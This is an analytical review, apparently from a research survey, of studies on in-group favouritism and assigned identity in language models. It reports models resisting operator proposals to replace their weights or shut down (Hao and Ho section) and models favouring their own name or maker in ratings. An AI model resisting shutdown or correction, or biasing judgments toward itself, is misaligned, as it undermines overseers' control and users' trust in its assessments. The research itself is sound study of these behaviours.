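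The method for separating a norm from an identity effect can also separate a model's standing preference for a name from an identity effect. Gemini's scores of 0.989 and 0.556 average 0.77, about 0.27 above the neutral 0.5. That gap is its standing preference for its own name over GPT. Half the difference between the scores, 0.22, is the identity effect. For GPT-4o against Gemini, the standing preference is close to zero and the identity effect is 0.47. Both calculations are rough because some scores are almost at the ends of the scale.

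Rewording the instructions made little difference. The results also held when the researchers replaced "love" and "war" with words that people might use to review a chatbot, such as "accurate" and "unreliable". With those words, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.99 under its own name to 0.00 under Gemini's.

### Companies, chief executives and an invented chatbot

Preferences for the companies also followed the assigned name. GPT-4o's score for OpenAI over Google was 0.98 when the prompt called it ChatGPT and 0.10 when the prompt called it Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for Google over Anthropic fell from 0.74 to 0.13 when the prompt called it Claude. Lehr and colleagues compare this to the way people's self-regard extends to their groups. But the identity statement names the company as well as the model, so the preference for the company need not have come from a preference for the model.

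Chief executives are a better test of whether the favoritism spreads, because the prompt does not mention them. The assigned identity had a much weaker effect on preferences between them. GPT-4o's score for OpenAI's Sam Altman over Anthropic's Dario Amodei fell from 0.80 to 0.67 when the prompt called it Claude. Gemini scored Google's Sundar Pichai at about 0.95 or higher whatever name it was assigned. Lehr and colleagues suggest that these preferences changed less because the executives are famous.

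The results also held for Kingo, the invented chatbot, and Ramp AI, its invented maker. GPT-4o preferred GPT to Kingo when told that it was ChatGPT (0.92). When told that it was Kingo, it almost always preferred Kingo (0.001), and it gave every good word to Ramp AI and every bad one to OpenAI. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferences also reversed, from 0.92 to 0.06 for the chatbots and from 0.96 to 0.20 for the companies. Kingo is the closest the study comes to a minimal group, although it is a group of only one member.

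### Ratings of candidates and software

Lehr and colleagues next asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three invented business decisions. One prompt described a job candidate who admired one chatbot and called another "mediocre and overrated". The other two described security software and a medical chatbot. Each product used one model, which supposedly made it better than a competitor that used another. The models answered several questions about each option on a seven-point scale.

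The table shows how much higher the models rated the option linked to their real name than the option linked to a rival, averaged over two rivals. Negative numbers mean the models rated the rival's option higher.

| Option | GPT-4o, true name | GPT-4o, rival's name | Gemini, true name | Gemini, rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.22 |
| Security software | +0.14 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
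| Medical chatbot | +0.20 | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.35 |

There were 24 tests, covering every combination of two models, three decisions, two rivals and two identities. In 20 of them, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned name. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its tests. Gemini did so in eight, showed no significant preference in three and favored the rival's option in one. In that last test, Gemini rated a medical chatbot as safer when Claude powered it, even when the prompt called the model Gemini. The gap grew from 0.14 to 0.38 points when the prompt called it Claude, so the assigned identity still had an effect, although Gemini preferred Claude's product under either name.

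The differences are small, mostly less than a quarter of a point. Lehr and colleagues also report that a random rating of the option matching the assigned name is higher than a random rating of the other option 65.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. A small gap can produce this figure because the ratings barely varied between sessions. The figure does not measure the share of decisions that the bias would change, since the models rated one option per session and never had to choose. A good candidate would usually still be rated as good, and the bias would matter mainly between closely matched candidates.

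The ratings are still better evidence against simple compliance than the word lists, because asking a model to assess a job candidate doesn't invite it to take sides the way asking it to divide "love" and "agony" between two chatbots does. However, the candidate's description praises one chatbot and insults another, so a model may be lowering the scores of candidates who insult it rather than raising the scores of those who praise it.

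### Does mentioning the name explain the effect?

Lehr and colleagues used their negated prompts to test for priming, psychologists' term for the effect of mere exposure, which should raise the preference for a name even when the prompt denies it. They tried three wordings, with these scores for each model's real name:

| Wording after "You are not …" | GPT-4o, not ChatGPT | GPT-4o, not Gemini | Gemini, not Gemini | Gemini, not ChatGPT |
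|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a different prominent large language model" | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| "You are a major LLM from a different family" | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| "or any other model trained by" its maker | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

With the first two wordings, both models preferred their real name less when the prompt denied that name than when it denied the rival's, which is the opposite of what priming would cause, although the difference for Gemini with the first wording was not significant. The results with the third wording did fit priming, and Lehr and colleagues accept that priming may play some part. But it cannot explain most of the effect, because the largest difference in the direction it predicts was 0.16, compared with 0.94 between telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT and telling it that it was Gemini.

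The mixed results may come from other differences between the prompts. The first two wordings identified the model as another well-known chatbot, while the third only specified that it was not one of a particular company's models. The third wording had the effect closest to that of merely showing the model a name.

A skeptic can also object that the task offers only two names, so "You are not ChatGPT" rules out one of them and works as a hint to favor Gemini. Adding a third and fourth name would weaken this hint. Mentioning ChatGPT without referring to the model's identity, for example by stating that many students use it, would test the effect of exposure to the name alone.

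### Does a request for neutrality cancel the role?

The other objection is that the models may have been role-playing. Lehr and colleagues tested this by also asking them to be "neutral and unbiased". In the word task, this request lowered GPT-4o's score under its true name from 0.94 to 0.84 and hardly changed its score under Gemini's name. The request had no significant effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

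These scores leave out refusals. GPT-4o refused the task in 65 of 480 sessions with this request and in 91 of 480 when told only to "be neutral". The task requires the model to choose a name for every word and not to answer randomly, so refusing may be the most neutral response available. GPT-4o therefore complied more than its scores suggest.

In the six business-decision comparisons where Claude was the rival, the chance that the matching option got the higher rating fell from 66.1% to 64.9%. The starting figure for all the business comparisons was 65.6%. Almost all of the fall came from GPT-4o's ratings of job candidates, where the effect of the assigned name shrank by about 40%. The other five comparisons showed no detectable change.

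Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models were not just playing a role. But the request does not remove the role, because "You are ChatGPT" is still in the prompt. The models also had little opportunity to correct themselves when giving ratings, because each session showed only one option and a rating of 5.2 instead of 5.0 does not look biased on its own.

A more specific request, like the one Lei and colleagues used, might work better. For example, a researcher could tell a model to ignore which chatbot a candidate prefers. To test role-play more directly, the researcher could give the model no identity and ask it to predict how ChatGPT would complete the word list. If the predictions matched the answers given under "You are ChatGPT", role-play would be enough to produce the result.

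### Pronouns instead of names

Lehr and colleagues' last argument against role-play comes from a version of the task without chatbot names. The models paired the good and bad words with "I", "me" and "myself" or with "they", "other" and "not me". With no system prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.999 in favor of the self words and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.78. When the choice was "we" and "us" or "them" and "others", they scored 0.98 and 0.81. The researchers infer that the models already associate "me" with "good", and that an identity statement attaches a name to "me".

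This explanation fits all the results, including GPT-4o's lack of preference for its own name in the API. Still, the association may not concern the model itself. "Me" may appear near positive words in the training text because people write warmly about themselves and their own side. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come from this text, and Hu and colleagues found the same slant in base models' sentences beginning "We are" and "They are". The phrase "not me" is also a natural reply to "failure" or "dumb", whoever is speaking.

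Chat training also gives a model a role, even without a system prompt. The pronoun test shows that a preference for "me" does not depend on an identity statement, but not whether that preference is more than a learned pattern of word use.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the name swap on the leading models of 2026, though the swap should still be possible with many of them. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models claimed to be a different model at least once without being prompted to. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time.

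Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, come closest to telling a model that it is a different model, but they changed the label on a piece of work instead of the model's own identity. They tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so its writing style could not reveal which model had made the selection. The models then rated these selections on a seven-point scale. Each selection had a label that attributed it, truly or falsely, to the model rating it or to "another language model".

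All ten models rated selections higher when they were labeled "your own selection" than when they were labeled as another model's, by 0.43 points on average. Who had really made the selection had no significant effect. Unlike Lehr and colleagues, the researchers also had ratings without labels, so they could tell whether a model raised its ratings of work labeled as its own or lowered its ratings of work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the former by 0.28 points and left the latter about the same. GPT-5.5 did the reverse, lowering the latter by 0.34 points. Six models raised their ratings of work labeled as their own and also lowered their ratings of work labeled as another model's.

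In a follow-up with research proposals, judges rated proposals higher for novelty but lower for feasibility when the proposals had the judges' own label. Favoritism alone would have raised both ratings, so the judges' expectations about AI-written proposals may also have played a role.

Pinkowish's informal test in *LLMs Play Favorites* is closer to the original design. Models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had to choose among identical proposals from four AI companies. In some runs, the prompt told the model that one of the four companies had made it, which was usually false. Both OpenAI models in the test favored OpenAI even when the prompt named no maker. The order of the proposals also affected the choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first or last proposal 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

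Other recent work also finds that some models favor their makers even when they aren't assigned an identity. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own company than on others, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba were not. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that when asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models name Claude in 92% of answers, while other companies' models name it in 15%. *Value Leakage* (2026) found a bias toward Anthropic in Claude models, none toward OpenAI in GPT models, and a bias against Google in Gemini models.

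GPT-4o's lack of preference in the API is therefore a poor guide to how newer models behave when the prompt gives them no name. A current Claude model would probably prefer Claude even before its name was swapped.

### From chatbot names to humans and AIs

Lehr and colleagues' results make it more plausible that a model told it is human would favor humans. One false sentence about a model's identity was enough to change which model it preferred, even when the preferred chatbot did not exist. If assigned human and AI identities work the same way, changing the identity statement from AI to human should lead the model to pair good words with "human" instead of "AI".

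But a chatbot's name refers to the model itself, whereas "human" and "AI" refer to groups. A model that prefers the name ChatGPT when told it is ChatGPT is favoring itself, and it might not favor other AIs. The chief executives were the only people the models compared by name, and the assigned identity affected those comparisons least.

The false identities were also easy to accept. The researchers chose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash because these models only weakly associated themselves with their own names, and each false name still belonged to an AI. Chat models have learned that they are AIs much more thoroughly than they have learned their names, so a model might reject "You are a human", as Gemini partly rejected the name ChatGPT.

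A norm of favoring humans could also interfere. Developers have good reason to train models not to pair "human" with words like "agony", though few people would object if a model did this with "Gemini". A model told that it is an AI might therefore refuse the task or give humans the good words anyway. Claude's reluctance to insult a competitor suggests that this can happen even between chatbots. In a word task with "human" and "AI" as the two names, researchers would have to report refusals alongside the scores, because excluding refusals could remove the sessions in which the norm was strongest.

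## What a group label does when favoritism has a cost

A model gives up nothing when it pairs "love" with one chatbot's name and "agony" with another's, or when it chooses a column in Wang and colleagues' matrices, where the agent never allocates points to itself. Chen argues that such choices exaggerate the effect of a group label. Chen's experiments vary both the model's own group and its counterparts' groups, but all the groups are arbitrary, like Tajfel's, and nobody is labeled human or AI.

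### Separating the label from the history

Chen's societies usually have eight agents, split into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. The agents are known only by handles such as A1 and A8. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent's log records what it gave and received, along with everyone's group. For example, an entry might record that A7, a Blue, gave this agent 4 points and another Blue 6. After ten rounds, the agent's history consists of about thirty of these entries.

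The agent then makes a series of single decisions, each in a separate call with no memory of the others. Chen changes one thing at a time, such as whether the prompt includes the log or shows the recipients' groups. Favoritism is the number of points given to the in-group recipient minus the number given to the out-group recipient. Two differences matter most:

- The label effect is the extra favoritism that visible labels produce in an agent with no history.
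- The history effect is the extra favoritism that a history produces when the labels are visible.

Chen measured both with and without a stake. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, in points out of 10:

| | No stake | With a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Label effect | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| History effect | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Sum | 6.65 | 5.61 |

With no history and no visible labels, the agent cannot tell which recipient belongs to its group, so its favoritism should average about zero. A label effect of 6.23 therefore means a split of about 8.1 to 1.9. Without a stake, the effect of ten rounds of history was so small that it could be zero. With a stake, the label effect fell by more than two-thirds, and the history effect became twice as large as the label effect.

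The difference between free and costly giving was much smaller when an agent had both a label and a history. Such an agent favored its group by about 6.7 points when giving was free and 5.6 when it was not. GPT-5.6 Terra favored its group by 10.0 points, the maximum, in both cases. The stake therefore mostly delayed the favoritism until the agent had a history, and hardly reduced it after that.

### Why the label effect fell

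Chen also changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time. With the original prompt, the agent gave all ten points to one recipient in 54–58% of trials. When Chen deleted only the sentence "you receive nothing either way", this share fell by more than half, to 25%, even though the agent still received nothing. This supports the instruction-following account, because a model told that it has no stake in the outcome may infer that it is supposed to consider the groups.

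Letting the agent keep points eliminated the all-or-nothing splits. The agent kept about four points, and the label effect fell to about 2.6. Chen describes the remaining six points as divided almost evenly, but if the gap was 2.6, the in-group recipient got about 4.3 points and the other about 1.7. The in-group share of the points given away was then 72%, compared with about 81% for GPT-4.1-mini when the agent could not keep any. Favoritism therefore fell much less when measured as a share than when measured in raw points.

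The same problem affects comparisons across models. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model. If Terra kept 7.75 points and gave the other 2.25 to its own group, its label effect would be the 2.25 that Chen reports, even though the out-group received nothing. Agents with a history kept at most 2.8 points, except in two models that showed almost no favoritism. Some of the history effect may therefore come from agents keeping fewer points, which leaves more to divide unequally.

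A stake also gives the model a third place to put points. A researcher could separate the effect of the cost from the effect of the extra option by letting the model give points to someone in neither group. The model probably does not weigh its losses as a person would, because GPT-4.1-mini's results, scaled to ten points, were about the same whether it divided 4 coins or 100.

### Most models favored their group, but a few split evenly

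Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. The table shows ten of them, with the effects in points out of 10.

| Model | Label effect, no stake | History effect, no stake | Label effect, stake | History effect, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.72 | −0.24 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
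| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points without a stake. In all twelve, the effect fell by 2 to 7 points when the model could keep points. The history effect with a stake was about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen models.

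Favoritism usually increased with more history. Terra's favoritism was close to its maximum after two rounds, while that of GPT-4.1 and o3 was still changing between the tenth and twentieth rounds. Favoritism also extended to strangers who had a group label but no record of past exchanges. For GPT-4.1-mini with a stake, history added 3.49 points of favoritism between two such strangers, almost as much as it added between familiar peers.

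Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It may still have some tendency toward favoritism, because the agents in these societies create their own history. Astra's agents began with even splits, so none of them ever saw a group favor itself. In other models, the label produced some favoritism in the opening rounds, and the log then preserved it. The history effect is therefore not independent of the label, even though Chen's subtraction separates the two at the moment of decision.

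### Scripted histories

Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones to control what the agents saw. In one script each group favored itself, in another everyone split the points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favored the other group. In the fourth, each group generally favored itself, but the in-group recipient had always given the agent 0 to 2 points, while the out-group recipient had given it 8 to 10.

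The table shows favoritism in the task with a stake. The agents couldn't see the labels when they decided, but they could still look up the recipients' handles in their logs.

| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +5.97 | +1.15 | −5.04 | +4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | +6.42 | +0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
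| GPT-5.6 Terra | +8.96 | +0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +5.61 | +0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.21 | +0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +5.74 | +0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All eighteen models favored the other group after reading that their own group had done so. Greater generosity cannot explain this reversal, and neither can recall of Tajfel's work from textbooks, which report favoritism toward one's own group. Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed preference for their group and conform to the behavior they have observed.

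Direct reciprocity could produce much of the same pattern. When members of the agent's own group favor the other side, they also give the agent little, so an agent that repays people in kind would turn against them without following a group norm. In the fourth script, many models did respond to how individuals had treated them. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favored the stingy insider. When Chen made the labels visible, GPT-4.1 switched from favoring the outsider by 1.6 points to favoring the insider by 0.5, so the label still influenced it despite how the individuals had behaved.

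Reciprocity does not easily explain two other results. The agents favored labeled strangers, who had never given them anything. Most models also favored their group when the log showed only their own past choices, not what others had given them. GPT-4.1-mini did so by 5.07 points and Terra by 6.33, which suggests that these models partly copy their own earlier choices. Astra's favoritism was only 0.23 in this test but reached 4.96 when the log showed only the other agents' choices, so other agents' behavior could override its initial habit of splitting evenly.

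Opus 5.5, by contrast, imitated generosity toward the other group and repaid a generous outsider, but it hardly imitated favoritism toward its own group. Chen attributes this to a built-in reluctance to favor its own group. The cause could be a norm of fairness learned in training. However, copying the even splits from an experiment with arbitrary groups would not show whether the same norm covers humans and AIs.

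Chen tested the conformity account further by having two members of the agent's own group mistreat it for five rounds while the others went along. Afterward, either the offenders apologized, they returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. If favoritism comes from conformity to the group, it should be strongest after the reprimand, which shows what the group as a whole approves of. Terra's later favoritism toward the in-group was 2.3 points if nothing had happened, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points, and 9.3 after the reprimand.

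Chen also wrongly predicted that agents would be more generous to the group's other members after a tournament winner shared the prize with the group. Giving to them barely changed. Chen's explanation is that one act affects an individual's reputation, while a norm depends on repeated behavior. But a single reprimand had a large effect, so the number of group members involved may matter more than repetition.

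### Recognizing individuals under new names

Many models continued to favor their group when Chen hid the labels but left the history in place. An agent whose log identifies A3 as a fellow Blue can still tell that A3 is in its group without seeing "Blue" beside A3's name, so this result is not necessarily evidence of a deep-seated bias that no longer needs a label.

Chen checked this by giving the same two recipients new handles that did not appear in the log. With labels hidden, the new handles reduced favoritism to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 points to 0.11 in Haiku 4.5. With labels visible, they made no difference in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models and changed the result by at most 1.4 points in the other four.

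An agent therefore needs either a familiar name or a group label to apply its history to a recipient. In an experiment on humans and AIs, hiding the words "human" and "AI" would not be enough to remove the effect of history if the model could still recognize counterparts from earlier rounds.

### Small changes in wording

Chen repeated the experiment with the four prompt versions described earlier. Without a stake, replacing "group" with "team" brought the label effect to the 10-point limit in GPT-5.4 and Terra. With a stake, the label effect stayed small under every wording.

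The history effect was less stable. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced it from 3.77 to −0.10 points in GPT-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 in GPT-4o. Only the nine stronger OpenAI models kept a history effect above 2 points in all four versions, and Chen limits the strong form of the claim to them. The result in the worked example for GPT-4.1-mini therefore depends on how the prompt is worded.

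Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that adding a one-sentence persona made gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, less likely to refuse to divide points between arbitrary groups. The prompt either named the psychology experiment or presented the task as routine. The model refused between 10% and 24% of the time with no persona, and less than 5% of the time when given a sentence describing its personality as either warm and cooperative or skeptical and independent.

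When the prompt named the experiment and used Tajfel's Klee and Kandinsky groups, trials without a refusal showed favoritism of at least 2.1 points out of 10, both with no persona and with the cooperative one. The skeptical persona reduced this to about 0.8. Bose cautions that refusals removed different numbers of trials from each condition, so the averages are not strictly comparable. An experiment on assigned identity has the same weakness if a model told "You are a human" accepts a task that it would often refuse with no assigned identity.

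### Trust in Lee's simulated societies

Lee (2026) gave group labels a much larger role in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*. Lee used six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to simulate societies of 20 agents, divided between two invented groups, Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment it, cooperate, respond neutrally, offer an alliance, criticize it or gossip about someone else, so each agent acted about 25 times on average.

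Every agent had a trust score from 0 to 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised the two agents' trust in each other by 0.15, and a neutral response left it unchanged. The bias was an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group. When the prompts showed the partner's label, this bias ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3. Without the label, it was less than 0.008 from zero for every model.

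Two consecutive turns show how the bias arose. A Kappa agent that the prompt described as "diplomatic and fair" greeted a Tilon partner neutrally and complimented a Kappa partner, although its trust score for both was 0.50. In the Falcon societies, visible labels left average trust within groups at 0.670 but lowered trust between groups from 0.672 to 0.624. The agents were withholding goodwill from outsiders rather than showing more of it to insiders. No model criticized or gossiped more when labels were visible.

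These trust scores depend on the simulation's rules as well as the models' choices. Lee calculates that a one-percentage-point difference in how often the two groups receive compliments grows into about 0.012 points of trust bias over 500 turns. Roughly half of this comes from the rule that a compliment also raises the recipient's trust. The agents also saw their current trust scores before each choice, so an early preference could reinforce itself.

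Chen objects that such designs mix the effect of the label with the effect of the history, and the objection applies to Lee's simulation. Lee could separate the two effects by analyzing only each agent's first encounter, before it has any history to respond to. Chen also cites Lee's work as an example of interpreting favoritism that persists when labels are hidden as a lasting group bias, when agents may simply recognize individuals. That objection does not fit the published results, because Lee found almost no bias when labels were hidden. The bias Lee describes as invisible to audits occurred when labels were visible. It was hard to see because the agents changed who received compliments but did not commit more hostile acts. Lee does not seem to have published a reply.

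Agents in Lee's main experiment gave up nothing by acting, so the results are compatible with Chen's finding that labels matter more when favoritism requires no sacrifice. A third condition limited each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its own turns. The bias did not increase significantly in any model, and it fell from 0.100 to 0.062 in Qwen3. However, this limit is not a stake in Chen's sense, because an agent gained nothing by saving its offers.

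Lee also tested whether the models were just complying with the prompt. A second version of the prompt told agents that group cohesion could bring an advantage and that competition between groups mattered. If the bias came from following hints, this stronger hint should have increased it, but four of the six models showed less bias. Three of those four complimented almost everyone, which left little room for favoritism. Lee concludes that compliance is not the main explanation. The result is evidence against a simple version of the compliance explanation, but the models may have taken the talk of cohesion as a hint to be friendly to everyone.

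### What this implies for human and AI labels

Chen's results show that an arbitrary label can have an inflated effect when favoritism requires no sacrifice. Requiring one may not shrink the effect of "human" or "AI" by the same amount, because those words carry associations that "Blue" does not.

Research on people suggests that meaningful group labels can produce favoritism even when it has a cost. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) cites a 2007 study by Fowler and Kam in which people gave more to supporters of their own political party than to opponents, even when the money came out of their own share. *Social Priors* provides related evidence for models. Although sending money was costly in either case, the antisocially trained model sent about half as much to a person described as an AI-assistant user as to another person with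 the same record. However, that model had been retrained to distrust AI users, and the prompt did not assign it an identity.

Labels that name real kinds of AI may also have different effects from color labels. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used model family names as labels in groups of interacting agents. By giving some agents the wrong label, the researchers traced the effect on cooperation to the identity shown in the prompt. The study compared only AIs, so it doesn't show how a model would treat a human.

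Chen's study came closest to changing an assigned identity when it moved agents from one arbitrary group to another. Each agent later divided points between a stranger from its old group and one from its new group. Fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models favored the new group, Terra by 9.8 points. Some models, including Terra, still said they preferred their old group, so asking a model which group it belongs to would not have predicted its choices. This is weak evidence about how a model would behave when first told that it is human, because both groups were arbitrary and the agents had already spent several rounds in the new one.

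Chen's scripts could be adapted to test an AI allied with humans without using the word "allied". A model told that it is an AI would read a log in which other AIs consistently gave more points to humans. It would then divide points between a new human and a new AI, with the option to keep some. If it copied the log, it would favor the human, just as Chen's agents favored the other group after seeing their own group do so. Repeating the test with a log that had the same pattern of giving between arbitrary groups would show how much of the result came from copying and how much from the words "human" and "AI".

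## Identity set by a prompt and identity set by training

In nearly all experiments so far, the same prompt assigns the model its identity or group and presents the choice, so it is hard to rule out that the model is just following instructions. Researchers can instead train the identity into the model and then test it with a prompt that doesn't mention that identity. If the choices still depend on the identity, the wording of the test prompt cannot be the reason.

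### Five definitions of "I"

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho trained copies of five open-weight models on five definitions of what "I" refers to:

- Weights: the exact numbers that make up the trained model.
- Instance: one running process and its current conversation.
- Family: the whole series of models, past and future, taken as one self.
- Goal: whatever objective the model is pursuing.
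- Preference: the model's stable preferences, whatever they are.

Each definition also states what would end that self. Under the Weights definition, for example, the model ends when no copy of its weights exists. Training used 1,200 short questions and answers per definition. Another model checked that none of them expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment, so the trained models learned when they would "end" but not that ending was bad.

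In the main test, an operator proposes to end one of these five things, says the replacement would work equally well, and asks the model to approve or decline. The prompt describes the model as an AI system in a production service and does not define "I".

According to the paper's main text, training made models more likely than untrained ones to refuse to end the thing they identified with, by 45 points for Weights, 52 for Instance, 27 for Family, 8 for Goal and 24 for Preference. But the paper's own results for individual models don't support this description. They average out to these refusal rates:

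| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Models trained to identify with it | Models trained on the other four definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Instance | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preference | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Compared with the untrained models, the changes are about +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points. Compared with the other trained models, they are +47, +55, +24, +8 and +24, which is much closer to the published figures.

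The Weights, Instance and Family definitions had a clear effect in both comparisons. The Preference result depends on the baseline, because untrained models already refused almost every time and most of the training made models more willing to accept new preferences. The Goal result is sensitive to one model, gpt-oss-120b, which rarely gave a decision before training. Without that model, the Goal definition raised refusals by about 16 points over the untrained models.

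Hao and Ho report that training made models less likely to refuse in 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal would end something the model had not learned to identify with.

Every version of a model received the same test prompts, so these results are evidence against the simplest explanation, that the models were just following instructions. They do not rule out role-play, though. Most writing treats the end of a self as a loss, so a model that has learned to play a character who "ends" with its weights may defend those weights because such a character would.

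### The definition closest to a group identity

The Family definition is the closest to membership in a group. Models trained on it protected the series but gave up almost everything else more easily. They refused to replace their weights 5% of the time, down from 53% before training, and refused to replace their objective 33% of the time, down from 69%.

In another scenario, the operator proposes to shut the model down and give its work to a replacement. Family models approved 74% of the time if the replacement was identical to them and 28% if it came from an unrelated series. Untrained models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

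This apparent in-group favoritism may have another explanation, because the Weights, Goal and Preference models also showed gaps of 43 to 71 points, and their definitions do not mention a group. All four models may have preferred the replacement that preserved whatever they called "I". The unrelated replacement also had a different objective and different preferences, so a model might have chosen against it for other reasons. Under the Family definition, a model is the whole family, whereas each boy in Tajfel's Klee group was only one of its members.

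A scenario about copying avoids some of these problems because nothing is shut down. The operator proposes an extra copy of either the model itself or an unrelated one, in a setting that needs neither. Family models approved 42% of copies of themselves and 19% of copies of the other model, while untrained models approved 15% and 0%. The gap therefore grew from 15 to 23 points overall, but from about 2 to 28 points in the four models other than Gemma. Gemma reduced the overall increase because its approval of copying itself fell from 69% before training to 12% after Family training. These results are some evidence that a trained identity can make a model favor its own kind, although "its own kind" here means an exact copy and the alternative is always another AI.

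### Identities assigned by prompt

Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Self*, used system prompts to assign models similar identities, such as the model's weights or a stable character that persists across conversations. They then told each model that its identity might be switched and asked it to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2.

Across 15 models, the weights and character identities averaged about +0.6 when offered to models that held a different one. A paraphrase of the weights identity scored the same, which suggests the models were responding to its meaning. A version with contradictions inserted scored −1.7.

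Membership in a research program spanning several AI companies scored −0.8. The models' stated objection was that this described an affiliation and left out what they were. "An AI allied with humans" might draw the same objection, because a model could accept the "AI" part of the description and treat the alliance as a task.

In a second experiment with 13 models, those given one of six coherent identities chose to keep it in 75–96% of trials, while those given only their name and the words "an AI assistant" preferred to switch 84% of the time. Many favoritism experiments use an identity statement about that short, which may leave training to determine much of how the model describes itself. The assigned identity accounted for 15% to 55% of the variation in ratings, depending on the model, and newer Claude models distinguished more sharply between identities than older ones.

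However, keeping an identity is weak evidence of having adopted it. A follow-up experiment gave five models contradictory identities. In 36 of 48 setups, the models still gave their contradictory identity the highest average rating. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 preferred it every time, and Grok often explained that the description matched its system prompt. This is close to what we would expect under the instruction-following account. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred their contradictory identity less often, though Opus sometimes argued that the contradictions were productive.

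Douglas and colleagues also tested harmful conduct and argue that changing what a model identifies with can affect its behavior as much as changing its goals.

### Telling a model to drop the role

Asking the model to stop pretending is a more direct way to compare prompted and trained identities. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Character Training* with 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic and loving, in three small open models. They produced each persona in three ways: with a system prompt, further training, and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes.

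The models answered 500 prompts, then answered them again with an added instruction to drop the persona. One such instruction was to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to the model's real identity. A separate program then tried to identify the persona from each answer. Models with prompted personas often went back to answering as the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas persisted well in two models but poorly in the third, and trained personas persisted best on average.

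The same instruction would be useful in a test of favoritism because it would target the identity itself, whereas Lehr and colleagues' instruction asked for neutrality. If a model that had been told "You are a human" then stopped showing favoritism, it had probably been playing a role, though it might also just have obeyed the newer instruction. If the favoritism persisted, it would be harder to explain as role-play.

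But training a chatbot to be sarcastic is much easier than training it to claim that it is human, because that claim contradicts most of what the model has learned about itself. Maiya and colleagues did not test a persona that claims to be human, and they measured the models' style rather than how the models treated others.

### When a model does not accept that it is human

A model that rejects the prompt "You are a human" has not taken on a human identity, so its choices reveal little about the effect of having one. It is unclear how often models reject the prompt, because the best evidence comes from studies designed to test whether chatbots admit to being AIs.

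In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models whether they were human or AI, using 20 versions of the question. Most of the models answered that they were AIs almost every time when the prompt told them only to be a helpful assistant. When the prompt gave them a one-line persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most did so less than half the time.

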